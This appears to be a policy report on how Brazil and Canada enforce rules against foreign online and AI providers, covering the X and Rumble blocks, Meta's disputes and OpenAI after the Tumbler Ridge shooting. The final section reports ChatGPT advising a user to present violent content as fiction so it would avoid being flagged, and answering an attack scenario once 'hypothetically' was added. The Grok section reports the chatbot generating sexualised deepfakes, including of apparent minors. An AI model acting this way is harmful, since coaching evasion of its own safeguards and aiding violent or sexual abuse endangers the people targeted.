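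The families may have a better chance of collecting in California than either government, because California's law on enforcing foreign judgments covers damages but excludes fines and other penalties. The foreign court must have had authority over the defendant and given proper notice. Some daily fines for disobeying a court order can also be enforced. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the exclusion didn't cover a sum that a French court had awarded to a private rights holder for the defendant's repeated violations of an order. Brazil's code of civil procedure also gives such daily fines to the person who brought the case. A family in Recife that won an order against the company might therefore be able to collect in San Francisco, although Brazil's data protection authority could not collect its fines there.

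### What remains collectable at home

Without American help, the Canadian government can collect only from the company's assets in Canada. These could include a bank balance and payments due from business customers or from a payment company that holds the customers' money. The Californian company in the example takes C$800 million a year from Canadians, but if card payments go straight to an account in the United States, it may have very little in Canada at any given moment.

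A Canadian subsidiary is a separate legal person from its foreign parent, and C-34 has no rule making other companies in a group pay the operator's fine. The government could still seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, which might be valuable, or try to show that the subsidiary also operates the chatbot.

Article 12 of the Marco Civil makes a foreign company's branch, office or establishment in Brazil jointly liable for the company's fine, so the government can collect all of it there. But IRIS found the terminology for foreign companies' local operations imprecise, and a subsidiary with its own legal personality might dispute that it is an "establishment" of its parent. Article 12 covers fines for breaking the Marco Civil's own rules on data and communications, so collecting a fine under PL 2338 this way would require a similar provision.

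The Supreme Federal Court's rule on representatives may apply to companies that Article 12 does not cover. It requires even a provider with no other presence in Brazil to have a legal entity there that is liable for the provider's fines. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil new rules for internet application providers* (2026) reports that the data protection authority now enforces the duties in the May decree, so one agency could act against a provider both for lacking a representative and for the harm to the teenager.

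But the final ruling sets no minimum for how much money the representative must have. The Californian company could create a Brazilian entity with R$10,000 in the bank and route every subscription payment to California. Brazil could serve legal papers on that entity, which would formally owe the R$50 million but have almost no money to pay it.

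## Blocking services and seizing local assets

A foreign chatbot company with almost no money in Brazil still depends on other businesses there. Its users connect through Brazilian internet providers, get the app from Apple's and Google's stores, and often pay with cards from Brazilian banks. Brazilian judges can give orders to all of these businesses and have used this power against several foreign online services. The best-known case is X, formerly Twitter, which Brazil blocked for more than five weeks in 2024.

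### Who can order what in Brazil

Courts hold most of these powers. Article 139 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets judges take any measures needed to enforce an order, and criminal courts use it too. Other laws add more specific powers.

| Measure | Main legal basis | Who decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an online service | Article 12 of the Marco Civil; the ECA Digital; Article 139 | A court | Internet providers, on instructions from the telecoms regulator, Anatel |
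| Removing an app from stores | Article 139 | A court | Apple and Google |
| Freezing bank accounts | Code of civil procedure | A court | Banks, through an electronic system that links them to the courts |
| Making affiliates pay | Article 12 for a foreign company's local establishment; Article 50 of the civil code for other companies | A court | Banks |
| Cutting off payments or advertising | Article 139; the 2023 betting law for unlicensed gambling | A court; the Finance Ministry for gambling | Banks, payment companies and advertising platforms |
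| Stopping the use of personal data | The LGPD | The data protection authority | The company itself |

The AI bill, PL 2338, would also let regulators suspend the development, supply or operation of an AI system. If a foreign company ignored the suspension, the regulator would probably still need a court to order internet providers to block the service.

Brazil restricts payments most in gambling, where the law bars banks and payment companies from processing bets with unlicensed operators. It has no such rule for AI, but a judge could order Brazilian banks to refuse card charges from a particular chatbot company. The order would work even if the company kept all its money in California, because the customer's bank is in Brazil. It would not affect users of the free version.

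Lawyers disagree about how far Article 12 of the Marco Civil goes. It lists suspension among the penalties for breaking the law's rules on personal data and private communications, so critics argue that a judge can't suspend a company's service for disobeying other orders. Lower-court judges blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016, mostly because it had not handed over users' messages, and higher courts quickly reversed them. In 2020, two Supreme Federal Court justices voted to rule out suspending a service for failing to hand over users' messages.

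### How Brazil blocked X

The X case grew out of a criminal investigation into a campaign to expose and intimidate federal police officers. On 7 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Federal Court justice in charge, gave X two hours to block several accounts, including a senator's, or pay R$50,000 a day. Moraes (2024) writes that X received the order by email on 12 August and didn't comply, while Google and Meta complied with their blocking orders on time.

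A court officer then tried to find X's legal representative. The man named in the court's papers had left the role, and the officer got no reply from his successor, who managed X's Brazilian subsidiary. On 16 August Moraes gave X another 24 hours and threatened the new manager with arrest and a personal fine of R$20,000 a day. The next day X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, but that Brazilians could keep using the service.

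The closure left the court with nobody to serve, and the funds it had frozen in X's accounts didn't cover the fines. On 24 August Moraes made two Brazilian subsidiaries of Starlink, the satellite internet business that Elon Musk also controls, jointly liable for the fines. Four days later he gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. The court delivered this demand in a post on X, and the company let the deadline pass.

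On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed all the orders, paid the fines and named a representative. He told Anatel's president to carry out the suspension and report back within 24 hours. He also gave Apple, Google and the internet providers five days to set up technical barriers, and ordered Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps that could get around the block from their app stores. He put the orders to these companies on hold the same day to avoid disrupting other businesses unnecessarily, so the block depended on his instruction to Anatel. He kept a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or company that used a VPN or similar means to stay on X.

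Internet providers began cutting off X just after midnight on 31 August. Estimates of its Brazilian users ranged from about 20 million to 40 million. Its rival Bluesky gained more than a million Brazilian users in two days. Starlink told Anatel that it would not block X while its own accounts were frozen, but agreed to two days later. A panel of five justices unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September.

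By 13 September the court had collected R$18.35 million, about R$7.3 million of it from X and R$11 million from Starlink, and Moraes unfroze their accounts. X stayed blocked because it still had no representative and had not carried out the other orders.

On 18 September X worked again for many Brazilians, because the company had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, which relays data for a large share of the world's websites. Brazilian providers had been blocking X's own network addresses, and they couldn't block the new ones without cutting off unrelated sites that used them too. X said the restored access was an inadvertent side effect of changing suppliers. Cloudflare then reportedly separated X's traffic from that of its other customers, which let the providers restore the block. Its chief executive denied helping either side. Moraes set a fine of R$5 million for each day that X evaded the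 suspension.

X then began to comply. It blocked the accounts and reappointed the manager whom Moraes had threatened with arrest. On 27 September Moraes demanded another R$10 million for two days of evasion and R$300,000 from the manager. X paid after a delay, having first sent the money to the wrong bank. Digital Policy Alert's *Confirmed suspension of X (formerly Twitter) in Brazil* ends with the court allowing the service to return on 8 October. The fines totalled R$28.6 million, or about US$5.2 million.

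The block probably did more than the fines to make X comply. In his order of 30 August, Moraes wrote that the fines, Starlink's liability and the demands for a representative had so far been "totally useless". Two weeks later, the court had taken the money it was owed and X still had not complied. X did so only after losing its Brazilian audience for about three weeks, much of it to competitors.

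The messaging app Telegram had complied much faster. According to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*, the Supreme Federal Court suspended Telegram in 2022 for having no representative in Brazil, and the app returned once it chose one. A federal court suspended it again in 2023 for disobeying a ruling.

### Objections to the VPN fine and to charging Starlink

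Many Brazilians who supported the suspension of X objected to its breadth. *Nota pública sobre decisão do STF sobre VPNs* (2024), by the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, calls the suspension proportionate, given how often the company had disobeyed, and accepts the orders to internet providers. But it calls the R$50,000 VPN fine disproportionate and out of line with the court's earlier decisions on digital rights. VPNs have many lawful uses, such as connecting employees to an office network, and the fine was more than most Brazilians earn in a year.

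The fine also applied to people who had never been part of the case. Luiz Fux, one of the five justices, voted for the suspension on condition that it did not indiscriminately reach people and companies that had taken no part in the proceedings, Brasil de Fato reported. He made an exception for anyone who used X to get around the ruling, for instance by posting what the court had banned. The national bar association asked the court to review the fine, and a political party, Novo, challenged it.

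The majority's reasons mostly concerned X, not its users. Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 1188* (2024), a document from one of these challenges, summarises them: a company that does business in Brazil must obey its constitution and laws, it can't invoke freedom of expression to keep breaking them, and judges may take the steps needed to enforce their orders. In an opinion described in Expresso Carioca's *AGU defende manutenção da suspensão da rede social X no Brasil*, the Attorney General's office argued similarly that the suspension was a way to force compliance and did not aim to restrict what users could say. Neither argument explains why the court should fine ordinary users for reading X through a VPN.

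The orders against Starlink were at least as controversial. Correio Braziliense (2024) reported doubts about them in legal and political circles and, privately, within the court. Starlink sold internet connections, had its own investors and had not disobeyed any order to block accounts.

Moraes reasoned that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" because Musk directed both. He cited records showing that Musk held 78.7% of the voting shares in SpaceX, Starlink's parent company. He also cited a filing in which X's Brazilian subsidiary said it could not decide whether to obey court orders. Brazilian labour law makes companies in a group liable for each other's debts to workers, and the Superior Court of Justice has extended the idea to some civil and tax cases. Moraes also relied on Article 50 of the civil code, which lets courts disregard a company's separate legal personality when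 its owners abuse that status.

Article 50 is a weaker legal basis than the order implies. Since 2019 it has specified that belonging to the same group does not make one company liable for another's debts unless there has been an abuse, such as using a company for an unlawful purpose or mixing its assets with another's. X's closure of its office to escape court orders could count as an abuse, but Starlink had no part in it.

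An AI company with profitable sister companies in Brazil should expect judges to consider this argument again. The risk is greatest for Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have large outside investors with Brazilian businesses, but an investor that doesn't control a company is much harder to describe as part of its group.

### Rumble, which did not give way

The video platform Rumble refused to comply. The dispute concerned Allan dos Santos, a Brazilian commentator in the United States whom the police accuse of belonging to a criminal organisation that attacks public institutions. Moraes had ordered social networks to block dos Santos's channels in 2021, but dos Santos kept opening new ones. In *Petição 9.935*, Moraes (2025) recalls setting a fine of R$15,000 a day in 2022, to be taken directly from dos Santos's Brazilian bank accounts.

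In February 2025 Moraes ordered Rumble to block dos Santos's reactivated channel, prevent him from opening others and stop all payments to him from advertising, donations and subscriptions. The penalty for disobedience was R$50,000 a day. A court officer served the order on a Brazilian lawyer on 10 February. The law firm replied that it could represent the company in proceedings but had no power to accept documents for it. The lawyers resigned on 17 February. Two days later Moraes gave Rumble 48 hours to name a representative. The court's email reached the company's server, but nobody confirmed reading it. Meanwhile Rumble's chief executive, Chris Pavlovski, announced on X that the company would not obey.

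Moraes suspended Rumble throughout Brazil on 21 February. The company had less to lose than X did, because it had already blocked Brazilian users in December 2023 rather than remove content, and had only just returned.

Rumble and Trump Media, whose Truth Social network runs on Rumble's cloud service, sued Moraes in Florida on 19 February, two days before the suspension. Fortune (2025) reported that they filed the suit within hours of Moraes receiving the criminal charges against former president Jair Bolsonaro. They want the court to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States. According to the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, they argue that the orders conflict with the First Amendment, federal laws on online services and stored communications, and Florida's policy on foreign judgments, and that Moraes unlawfully interfered with their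 business.

The suit has moved slowly, partly because the companies had trouble serving Moraes. In May 2026, after months of failed attempts under the Hague Service Convention, the judge let them serve him by email. Brazil then argued that it was the real party in the case and asked the judge to dismiss the suit. That argument could decide the outcome, since American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits. On 23 June the judge allowed Brazil to take part, refused to let the companies win by default, and put off ruling on dismissal. *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit* (Lopez, 2026) reported in mid-July that the companies opposed Brazil's request. By then the American government had also imposed sanctions on Moraes.

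Winning the Florida case would protect Rumble's accounts and assets in the United States, but it would not restore the service in Brazil, because a Florida judge cannot give orders to Brazilian internet providers. Brazil's order can block Rumble in Brazil, but dos Santos can still broadcast to viewers elsewhere.

### Brazilian orders against AI services

Brazilian authorities have already threatened AI services with court action. In August 2025 the Attorney General's office gave Meta 72 hours to remove chatbots that posed as children and talked about sex. Meta had previously switched off some of its AI tools in Brazil after the data protection authority's 2024 order on training data.

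The largest case so far concerns Grok, which is built into X. At the end of December 2025, users began asking it to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Tech Policy Press' *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show minors. In early January, the governing Workers' Party, the left-wing deputy Érika Hilton and the consumer institute Idec asked federal prosecutors to investigate and seek Grok's suspension in Brazil.

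On 20 January, the data protection authority, the national consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors first recommended that X immediately suspend the accounts responsible and, within 30 days, set up procedures for finding and removing such images (Agência Brasil, 2026). IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* adds that X was to write a data protection impact assessment for Grok's image generation, and that the data protection authority opened a formal proceeding under the LGPD.

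Three weeks later, with the problem continuing, the same authorities ordered X to stop Grok from producing sexual images of children, or of adults who had not consented. X had five days to comply or face legal action and fines, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*. The order left Grok online, whereas Indonesia had become the first country to block the chatbot completely in January.

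The 2024 dispute made this order easier to deliver, since X had a Brazilian representative again. If X had refused to comply, a court could have ordered internet providers to block Grok's separate website and app. Blocking Grok inside X would have been harder, because providers can see that a customer is connecting to X, but encryption hides whether the customer is reading posts or asking Grok for a picture. A court would have had to rely on X to switch Grok off for Brazilians, or block all of X again.

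### What a block would do to each supply route

A chatbot with its own website and app is the easiest AI service to block, because it runs on the company's servers. Even an app already on a phone stops working once internet providers block the connection to those servers. If Brazil blocked ChatGPT, most people would probably move to Gemini or another competitor within a day, much as many X users moved to Bluesky. A determined minority would use VPNs. Cloudflare could again complicate the block, because ChatGPT also relies on it.

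Assistants inside larger products raise the same problem as Grok inside X. Meta AI is part of WhatsApp, which most Brazilians use to talk to their families, doctors and shops. A judge is unlikely to block WhatsApp to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice. A fine or order against Meta's Brazilian subsidiary would be more realistic.

Blocking an API first harms the Brazilian businesses that use it. Suppose a court ordered providers to block the API of a Californian company that had ignored a safety order. If a clinic in Recife used the company's model to sort patients, its nurses would have to sort them by hand. The clinic could switch to another company's model, but it would have to test it before trusting it with patients. The Californian company would lose the clinic's fees, perhaps a tiny part of its income.

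The block might also fail to stop many businesses from using the model. If the clinic's software runs on a rented server in Virginia, its requests to the model go from Virginia to California without passing through a Brazilian internet provider. Large cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, sometimes from data centres in São Paulo. Internet providers couldn't block those requests without disrupting everything else on the same cloud service.

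A court could instead order Brazilian customers to stop using the model by a certain date, or order a cloud company's Brazilian subsidiary to stop selling it. Both have staff and money in Brazil, so they would almost certainly obey. The provider would lose the same business as under a sudden block, but a deadline several months away would give the clinic time to replace the model, so patients would face much less risk.

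A court has even less influence over a provider whose model is built into another firm's product. Brazil could block the Munich company's bookkeeping program or order the company to use a different model. Either measure would hurt the Munich company, but the Californian provider might not notice losing its share of the Brazilian sales.

No court order can recall open weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Blocking a site that hosts the files would also cut Brazilian researchers off from the site's thousands of unrelated models. Courts have practically no way to reach a person running a small model on a laptop, but they can still act against people who run a model for others. The largest open models need expensive servers, so a business that offers one to the public usually has a hosting company and customers that investigators can trace.

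### Canada's courts and site blocking

Bill C-34 gives Canada's new Digital Safety Commission no power to block a service. The bill provides for compliance orders, penalties, undertakings and prosecutions, but not for orders to internet providers or app stores. Under a complaints procedure, the Commission can order a social media company to make content inaccessible in Canada if it sexually victimises a child or is an intimate image shared without consent. The company has to carry out the order itself, and the procedure doesn't cover chatbots.

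The Canadian government's 2021 proposal on online harms went further. It would have let a regulator ask the Federal Court to order internet providers to block a service that persistently failed to remove child sexual exploitation or terrorist content. Critics saw this as a threat to free expression, and the government dropped it.

Canadian internet providers can't block a chatbot on their own initiative, because section 36 of the Telecommunications Act forbids them to control the content they carry without approval from the CRTC, the telecoms regulator. In 2018 the CRTC refused a proposal from media companies for an agency that would list piracy sites to block, because the CRTC had no authority to set one up. The provinces have even less power over blocking. Quebec passed a law in 2016 to make providers block unlicensed gambling sites, but the courts struck it down because telecommunications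 is a federal matter.

The media companies Bell, Rogers and Groupe TVA then sued GoldTV, a service that sold their television channels without permission. Its operators stayed anonymous and ignored an order to stop. In November 2019 the Federal Court ordered most of Canada's large internet providers to block GoldTV's sites, although the providers had done nothing wrong. The order lasted two years, and the broadcasters had to cover the providers' reasonable costs. TekSavvy, a smaller provider, appealed and lost in 2021. The appeal court found that judges' general power to grant injunctions was enough to support the order and that section 36 did not prevent it. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

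Later orders have gone further. In 2022 Canada's Federal Court ordered internet providers to block pirate streams of ice hockey games during the games, using lists of addresses that were updated as the streams moved.

The Digital Safety Commission could try the same route against a foreign chatbot company. It would first register its compliance order with the Federal Court. If the company disobeyed, the Commission could ask for an injunction against internet providers, and perhaps against Apple and Google. No Canadian court has yet dealt with such a request. GoldTV involved private companies protecting their copyright, so the Commission would have to persuade a judge that a court can use the same power to help a regulator whose statute doesn't mention blocking.

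It would also have to show that a block was proportionate. In GoldTV the court considered whether blocking was necessary, how well it would work, what it would cost the providers and whether it would prevent lawful use. GoldTV had almost no lawful use, but millions of Canadians use ChatGPT to write letters or study for exams, and a block would restrict their freedom of expression under the Charter. It would be much easier to justify blocking a small companion app that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves and ignored every letter from the Commission.

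Canadian courts are also less likely than Moraes to make a sister company pay. In 2018 Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to let Ecuadorian villagers collect a US$9.5 billion pollution judgment against the oil company Chevron from its Canadian subsidiary, which had played no part in the pollution. The court held that the two were separate companies and that the subsidiary had not been used as a cover for fraud. By that reasoning, a Canadian regulator trying to collect a fine against X could not have taken the money from Starlink.

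## When foreign providers comply, adapt or withdraw

Fines and blocks put pressure on a foreign provider only while it wants users in the country. It can instead withdraw its product, as Rumble did in Brazil in 2023, or never launch it there. Whether an AI company would do either depends on what it stands to lose.

### Working out whether to stay

A provider facing a new national rule does better to stay than to leave if

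*P* + *L* > *C* + *S*

- *P* is local profit, meaning what the company earns from the country's users after the cost of serving them.
- *L* is the harm of leaving, on top of the lost profit. Rivals gain users who may never come back, and business customers in other countries start to wonder whether they will be next.
- *C* is the cost of local compliance, such as lawyers, tests and changes to the product. It includes the fines the company expects to pay for mistakes, which are usually far below the legal maximum.
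- *S* is the cost of the concession spreading. If a company gives way to one government, others may ask for the same.

A safety test costs about the same whether a million or a hundred million people in a country use the model, so *C* is larger relative to the size of the market in a small country. *S* doesn't shrink much with the market either, because other governments can copy a small country's law, although they are probably more inclined to copy a large country's.

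Suppose two countries each require an outside audit of every new chatbot model before its release. The figures in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Local profit (*P*) | 40 | 300 |
| Harm of leaving (*L*) | 15 | 100 |
| Cost of compliance (*C*) | 20 | 30 |
| Cost of the concession spreading (*S*) | 50 | 50 |
| Result of complying in full (*P* − *C* − *S*) | −30 | 220 |
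| Result of leaving (−*L*) | −15 | −100 |
| Result of offering only last year's model | 15 | 165 |

In the large market, *P* + *L* is 400 and *C* + *S* is 80, so the company stays. In the small market, the sums are 55 and 70, so leaving is better for the company than complying in full.

The company's third choice is to offer a reduced version. It could keep selling last year's model, released before the audit rule existed, and hold back the new one. Suppose that in the small market the old model earned 30, lost 5 because some users moved to rivals, and cost 10 in compliance and spread. The company would come out 15 ahead, better than with either alternative. In the large market, the old model might earn 220, lose 40 to rivals and cost 15, leaving 165. Complying in full would leave 220, so the company would release the new model there.

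The small country's result depends heavily on *S*. If the company expected nobody to copy the audit rule, complying in full would be worth 20 in the small market, and the company would release the new model there too. The result is similar if the EU already requires the same audit, because the company has then already paid for most of the work and set the precedent.

Delaying a launch is another way to offer a reduced version. A provider that waits nine months gives up nine months of profit but learns what the rules will be. For a new chatbot that loses money on its free users, that profit may be close to zero, but the delay still hurts the provider because rivals spend those months signing up people it would have served.

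Companies don't publish these numbers, so outsiders can usually only infer them from what companies do. Owners also act on principle or out of anger, which the inequality leaves out.

### Why Meta blocked news and Google paid

The Online News Act, which Canada's Parliament passed in June 2023, requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations whose work they make available, including through links. If the talks fail, an arbitrator can decide the price. The law affected only Google and Meta. Under draft rules published that September, the government estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year and Facebook about C$62 million.

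Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August 2023, before the law took effect. Google had threatened to remove Canadian news links from its search results, but on 29 November it agreed instead to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single body that shares the money among publishers.

The inequality explains fairly well why Meta refused to pay even though its bill was smaller than Google's. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it had little profit to lose by removing it. Facebook users couldn't easily take their friends and family to another network, and traffic figures from the first weeks showed no noticeable drop in Canadian use. Removing news would have made Google's search engine much worse, and its users can switch to Bing in a few seconds. Google also got a lower price than the draft rules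 implied, with a fixed total, and didn't have to bargain with each newspaper.

Both companies had reason to worry about precedent. Australia had passed a similar law in 2021, and other governments were considering their own. If Meta had paid for links in Canada, refusing to pay elsewhere would have been harder.

Meta kept its Canadian users and advertisers and removed only news, the content that created the duty to pay. The profit at stake was therefore its tiny profit from news, not all of its profit from Facebook in Canada. An AI provider could respond in the same way to a rule about one feature, such as editing photographs of real people. The chatbot duties in Bill C-34 are harder to avoid this way because they apply to the whole service. A provider could try to take its chatbot outside the bill's definition by stopping it from simulating friendship or therapy, but a general assistant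 that nobody can confide in would be difficult to build and less popular.

The block did much more damage to publishers than to Meta. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2023 the federal government tried to pressure Meta by pulling its own advertising from the company, worth about C$10 million a year. Meta, whose worldwide revenue in 2022 was about US$117 billion, went ahead with the block.

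More than three years later, the government seems closer to giving way than Meta does. Meta was still blocking news links in early November, with preliminary talks under way (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*). Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico that trade talks between Canada and the United States would "very likely" resolve the dispute (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Heer sees no way that Meta would restore news if it had to pay for links. He infers that Meta expects the government to rewrite the law or, more likely, repeal it, as it repealed its digital services tax, and he thinks Meta told Politico this to add pressure. The minister, Marc Miller, wouldn't discuss the talks (Global News, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal,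 Miller says*), but he has said that this law and the one on streaming services "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would" (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*).

Public money is replacing some of what the platforms were supposed to pay. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) counts roughly $1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 federal budget. He concludes that the government has largely abandoned its strategy of making the platforms pay.

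Google's agreement shows that Canada can get money from a foreign company when its product would be worse without the regulated content. But Google's payments may not last, because they depend on a law that the government may now give up to settle with Meta.

### How Meta bargained with Brazil's data protection authority

Meta changed its privacy policy in June 2024 so it could train AI models on public posts by its Brazilian users. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop immediately or be fined R$50,000 a day. The authority, which counted 102 million Facebook users in Brazil, objected that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it too hard to opt out and failed to protect children's data.

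Two weeks later Meta switched off generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers in WhatsApp. Meta announced that it was suspending the tools while it dealt with the authority's questions, so in this case the motive was clearly regulatory. On 23 July it launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and several other countries, but not in Brazil.

The authority had ordered Meta to stop training, not to remove any tools. Meta may have worried that running the tools could break the order. It may also have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were missing. Meta's statement doesn't show which reason mattered more.

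The authority lifted its ban on 30 August after Meta submitted a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, give users and non-users a simpler form for objecting, and leave out data from people under 18 until the authority finished its investigation. Meta AI launched in Brazil in October.

The daily fine would have come to about R$18 million over a year, which is trivial for Meta. The threat to its access to Brazilian data mattered more, because Brazilians write a great deal on Facebook and Instagram in Portuguese, and a model that serves Brazil needs such text. Once the authority accepted notices and an opt-out in place of a ban, the cost of compliance was small compared with the value of such a large market.

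Meta was allowed to train on adults' public posts, as it had wanted from the start. Brazilian users gained protections they hadn't had in June, but went without some AI tools for a few months. Unlike the Canadian news dispute, this one ended in under two months, partly because it was over conditions that Meta could easily meet.

### Why Bard and Claude reached Canada late

The launch dates of chatbots don't follow a simple pattern, though people often cite Canada's wait of almost a year for two of the best-known ones as evidence that regulation keeps AI out.

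| Product | United States | Canada | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 |
| Google's Bard, now called Gemini | March 2023 | February 2024 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | April 2024 | October 2024 |

Google opened Bard to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out Canada, Brazil and the EU. In the EU, Ireland's data protection authority publicly confirmed that it was waiting for information from Google. No Canadian regulator made a comparable statement about Bard. Google spoke in general terms about launching carefully and talking to regulators, but did not name a Canadian rule preventing a launch there.

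Commentators suggested three legal reasons why Google held Bard back from Canada. AIDA was before Parliament, and the federal privacy commissioner was investigating ChatGPT. Google was also fighting the Online News Act, so it might have withheld Bard as leverage or because a chatbot that summarises news could have increased Google's payments to news publishers.

The dispute over news best fits the timing of Bard's Canadian launch, which came about ten weeks after Google's settlement, but this is still a guess. AIDA and the privacy investigation are weaker explanations because both were still pending when Google launched Bard, and OpenAI kept ChatGPT available in Canada throughout. Language doesn't explain the delay, because Bard already worked in English.

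Even less is known about why Claude was delayed. Anthropic expanded the app to 95 countries in October 2023, again without Canada or Brazil, and gave no reason for the wait in its later launch announcements. It was much smaller than Google at the time and may have been short of computing power, or of lawyers to check each country's rules. If it was short of lawyers, regulation would be part of the cause, but the obstacle would be the fixed cost of legal review rather than any particular duty in the law.

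Google released Bard in Brazil seven months before releasing it in Canada, although Brazil had a newer and stricter data protection law and its own AI bill before the Senate. Meta released Meta AI in Canada six months before releasing it in Brazil, while it was blocking news in Canada. Ranking the two countries by strictness can't explain both release orders.

### What pressure on OpenAI achieved after Tumbler Ridge

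On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but hadn't told the police. The company referred users to the police only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to Newsday, and no Canadian AI statute required it to do more.

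The federal government could still use publicity and the threat of a law. AI minister Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February, and Global News reported that the justice, public safety and culture ministers joined the meeting. According to a headline in The Logic, the government threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes.

OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), replied in writing two days later. She promised direct contact points with Canadian police, which she described as a response to the ministers' request. She also promised to direct distressed users to local helplines and to get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after being banned, and OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public.

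The letter also explained that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria so that reviewers could treat someone as a potential imminent risk even if the person hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. But she also wrote that the company had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change came before the meeting in Ottawa. The ministers can clearly take credit for the police contact points, but their influence on the new criteria is less clear.

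Solomon complained that the promises lacked a detailed plan, Global News reported, and he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video on 4 March. Solomon said Altman agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any missed ones to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, the request covered every message flagged in the past year. Altman also agreed to provide a report on how OpenAI identifies high-risk users. Solomon would also ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine the company's model, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

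OpenAI described the call more cautiously. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson mentioned stronger referral criteria but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases. BetaKit also noted that Altman's commitments closely mirrored those in the letter. The next day Altman spoke to British Columbia's premier, David Eby, who said Altman had agreed to apologise to the town and help develop recommendations on mandatory reporting, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*.

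Michael Geist told BetaKit that a lower threshold for mandatory reporting could harm privacy, and compared it to asking Google to monitor emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

Political pressure was much less effective at getting information. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the chat records. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that managers had overruled reviewers who wanted to alert the RCMP. The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents, and the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details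 of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The public learned what was in the conversations from *Mother Jones*, which reported on 24 September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar, on her second account, to present violent material as fictional so that it would "never get flagged again". When she asked for a scenario about attacking a college campus with a shotgun, the chatbot first declined. After she added the word "hypothetically", it answered and estimated how many people she might hit. The reporter, Mark Follman, told CTV that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, adds that OpenAI would not tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

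Solomon's office admitted that the minister hadn't known about these specific conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). By then, seven months had passed since the first meeting. In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had also advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

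The police had more success with the companies than politicians did. An RCMP spokesman said investigators had used every available legal process to get information from digital platforms and that all the companies had complied, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Criminal investigators have established legal powers that a minister meeting with a company lacks. The minister also can't check whether the company has done what it promised.

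The pattern fits the inequality. A police contact point and a list of Canadian helplines cost OpenAI very little, while refusing them after a school shooting would have hurt its reputation everywhere. Handing over chat records or accepting a legal duty to warn the police could set an expensive precedent, and OpenAI has fought both. On 18 November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it has no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI had earlier tried to move the cases to British Columbia. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under the province's wrongful death rules.

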